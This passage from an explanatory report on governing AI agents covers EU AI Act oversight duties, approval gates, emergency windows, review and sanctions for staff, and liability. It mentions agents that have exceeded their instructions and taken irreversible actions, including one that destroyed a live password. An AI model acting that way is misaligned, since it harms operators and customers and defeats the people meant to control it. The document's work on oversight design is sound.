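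The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements for overseers are close to the conditions for a fair approval, although the article doesn't mention time. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

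If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. An agent that only loses its operator's money wouldn't trigger these duties.

Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law can meet "the monitoring obligation" by fulfilling those duties instead. The wording is unclear on whether this also replaces the duty to suspend use, so a payments company covered by the exception should plan to suspend use anyway.

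Neither article provides for suspending human oversight while a high-risk system is running. If the provider's instructions require a person to approve restarts, a deployer that opens a window without that approval would probably breach Article 26, unless the instructions allow for emergencies. A deployer that wants this option should ask the provider to write the conditions into the instructions beforehand.

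### When an agent falls under these articles

The two articles don't apply yet. They are among the high-risk rules postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Annex III covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's intended purpose. The provider sets this purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A supplier that markets an agent for almost any task can't avoid the rules just by adding a line to its terms of service that excludes high-risk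 uses.

The payments company's operations agent probably isn't high-risk now, but giving it another job could make it so. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives sifting CVs and managing performance as examples of high-risk purposes, and notes that an organisation that creates an agent for such a purpose can itself become a provider. So if the company had an agent rate its approvers for their annual appraisals, it could take on a provider's duties, including detailed technical documentation and a conformity assessment before use.

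Adding a human approver wouldn't take the system out of the high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't change the category either, because the guidelines treat agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

### Would an approval button be enough?

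An approval button on its own would almost certainly fall short of Article 14. The article lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What overseers must be able to do | What the button provides | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Nothing | Training and a view of the agent's recent actions |
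| Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing | Training, perhaps with planted test requests |
| Interpret the output correctly | Nothing, if the screen shows only a summary | The exact call and its likely consequences |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to refuse a held action | A way to undo actions that have run |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A way to block one action while the agent keeps working | A halt and a plan for half-finished work |

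A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints it can't override and mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. A gate outside the agent works well as such a constraint, but the approval screen in the rotation case doesn't help the overseer make that decision.

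Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. A gate that allows most actions automatically could satisfy the article if trained staff can follow what the agent does and stop it.

Henri Sirkkavaara goes further in *Article 14 at runtime*, a debate on the Commission's Futurium platform. He argues that effective oversight of agents requires a recorded decision for every consequential action. He promotes his own software for this, and the text of Article 14 doesn't mention such a requirement. Remy Wehrung replies that the first question is why somebody gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data together. Sirkkavaara agrees that whoever granted the permissions has to justify them, but maintains that records of individual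 actions let others check the justification. In the rotation case, Wehrung's question would be for whoever let the agent destroy a live password, rather than for the engineer who clicked "approve".

### Reviewing the decision, whatever the outcome

Every window needs a review, including those that cause no harm. If the company reviews only bad outcomes, it will punish some careful people and miss some careless ones. For example, an incident lead might open a window without checking whether the approval service is down, and the agent might happen to make no mistakes. That decision would still be worse than the one at 02:08 that led to 1,000 euros of damage.

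The reviewer should establish what the people involved could see when they acted before discussing what would have been better. If the gate or the agent behaved unexpectedly, she should also ask the supplier for an explanation. Each correction needs an owner with the budget and authority to make it. In the rotation case, reminding engineers to read carefully would be a poor result because it leaves the screen and the workload unchanged.

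The review should also be separate from any disciplinary process. An engineer who fears losing her job will say as little as possible, but the company needs to know that she never opens the link. A reviewer who finds signs of deliberate misuse can pass the case to someone else.

### Protection for good faith, sanctions for misuse

Staff who expect trouble for stopping an agent will wait too long. *Non-Retaliation for Break-Glass*, a page of guidance on AI governance, recommends protecting anyone who triggers an emergency stop in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary. Internal auditors would check this protection every year, partly through confidential interviews with people who have used the procedure. This advice is untested, but the reasoning is sound, because punishing false alarms also discourages staff from raising real ones.

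That guidance uses "break-glass" for stopping a system. Extending the protection to people who open a window requires more care, since a mistaken window can harm customers who had no say in it. The company should protect staff who follow the emergency rules but honestly misjudge the situation. It should equally protect anyone who refuses to give the second signature, because the signature only works as a check if people feel safe withholding it.

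Penalties should depend on what a person did and knew, not on the size of the loss. The payments company might use a scale like this:

| Conduct | Response |
|---|---|
| Halting the agent on a false alarm | No penalty |
| Opening a needless window honestly and within the rules | No penalty, and a review of the rules |
| Approving without reading, despite having time and clear information | Coaching, then loss of approval rights if it continues |
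| Opening a window to clear a slow queue | Loss of the right to open windows, and possibly a formal warning |
| Giving a false reason, using a colleague's key or tampering with the log | Disciplinary action, up to dismissal |
| Punishing someone for a halt or pressing them to approve | Disciplinary action against the manager |

The last row matters most for the approver's power to refuse. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on providers and deployers, but they don't cover how a company should treat its own staff. The company has to write such a scale itself, and staff should know it before their first night on call.

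### Naming a responsible party before the agent acts

Blycha and colleagues argue that a legal person, meaning an individual or an organisation that can hold duties and be sued, should be responsible for an agent before it acts. Existing technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap, and expect courts to struggle to trace responsibility afterwards when many agents act quickly across several organisations.

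The responsibility gap looks fairly small for an agent that one company runs behind its own gate. In a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The payments company would probably fail too if it blamed its agent. Surapani and colleagues also assign operational responsibility to the organisation that selects the model and tools, sets the policies and provides the credentials.

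The company would also struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. Blycha and colleagues point out that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. In published incidents, agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director couldn't approve such an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority.

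The supplier may also be liable. In 2024, a US court let a case proceed on the claim that Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent in the legal sense. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

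Advance registration would help more where the responsible party is hard to find, such as when agents from different companies act together or staff run agents without telling their employer. It would also give insurers a known party to cover. This would matter especially if lawmakers adopted strict liability, under which the registered party would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability as an unsettled question and list empirical validation of their system as future work.

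A register could also create a new crumple zone if a company registered the engineer on call, or a subsidiary with no money to pay damages. The registered party should therefore be an organisation that controls the agent and can compensate people. That organisation still has to divide the work internally.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes such a division for developers of models that pose systemic risks. These developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible suitable staff, money, information and computing resources. At the payments company, the head of operations could own the risk from the agent and have a budget for more approvers and the authority to change the approvers' screen. The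 head of risk could check the work and report to the board.
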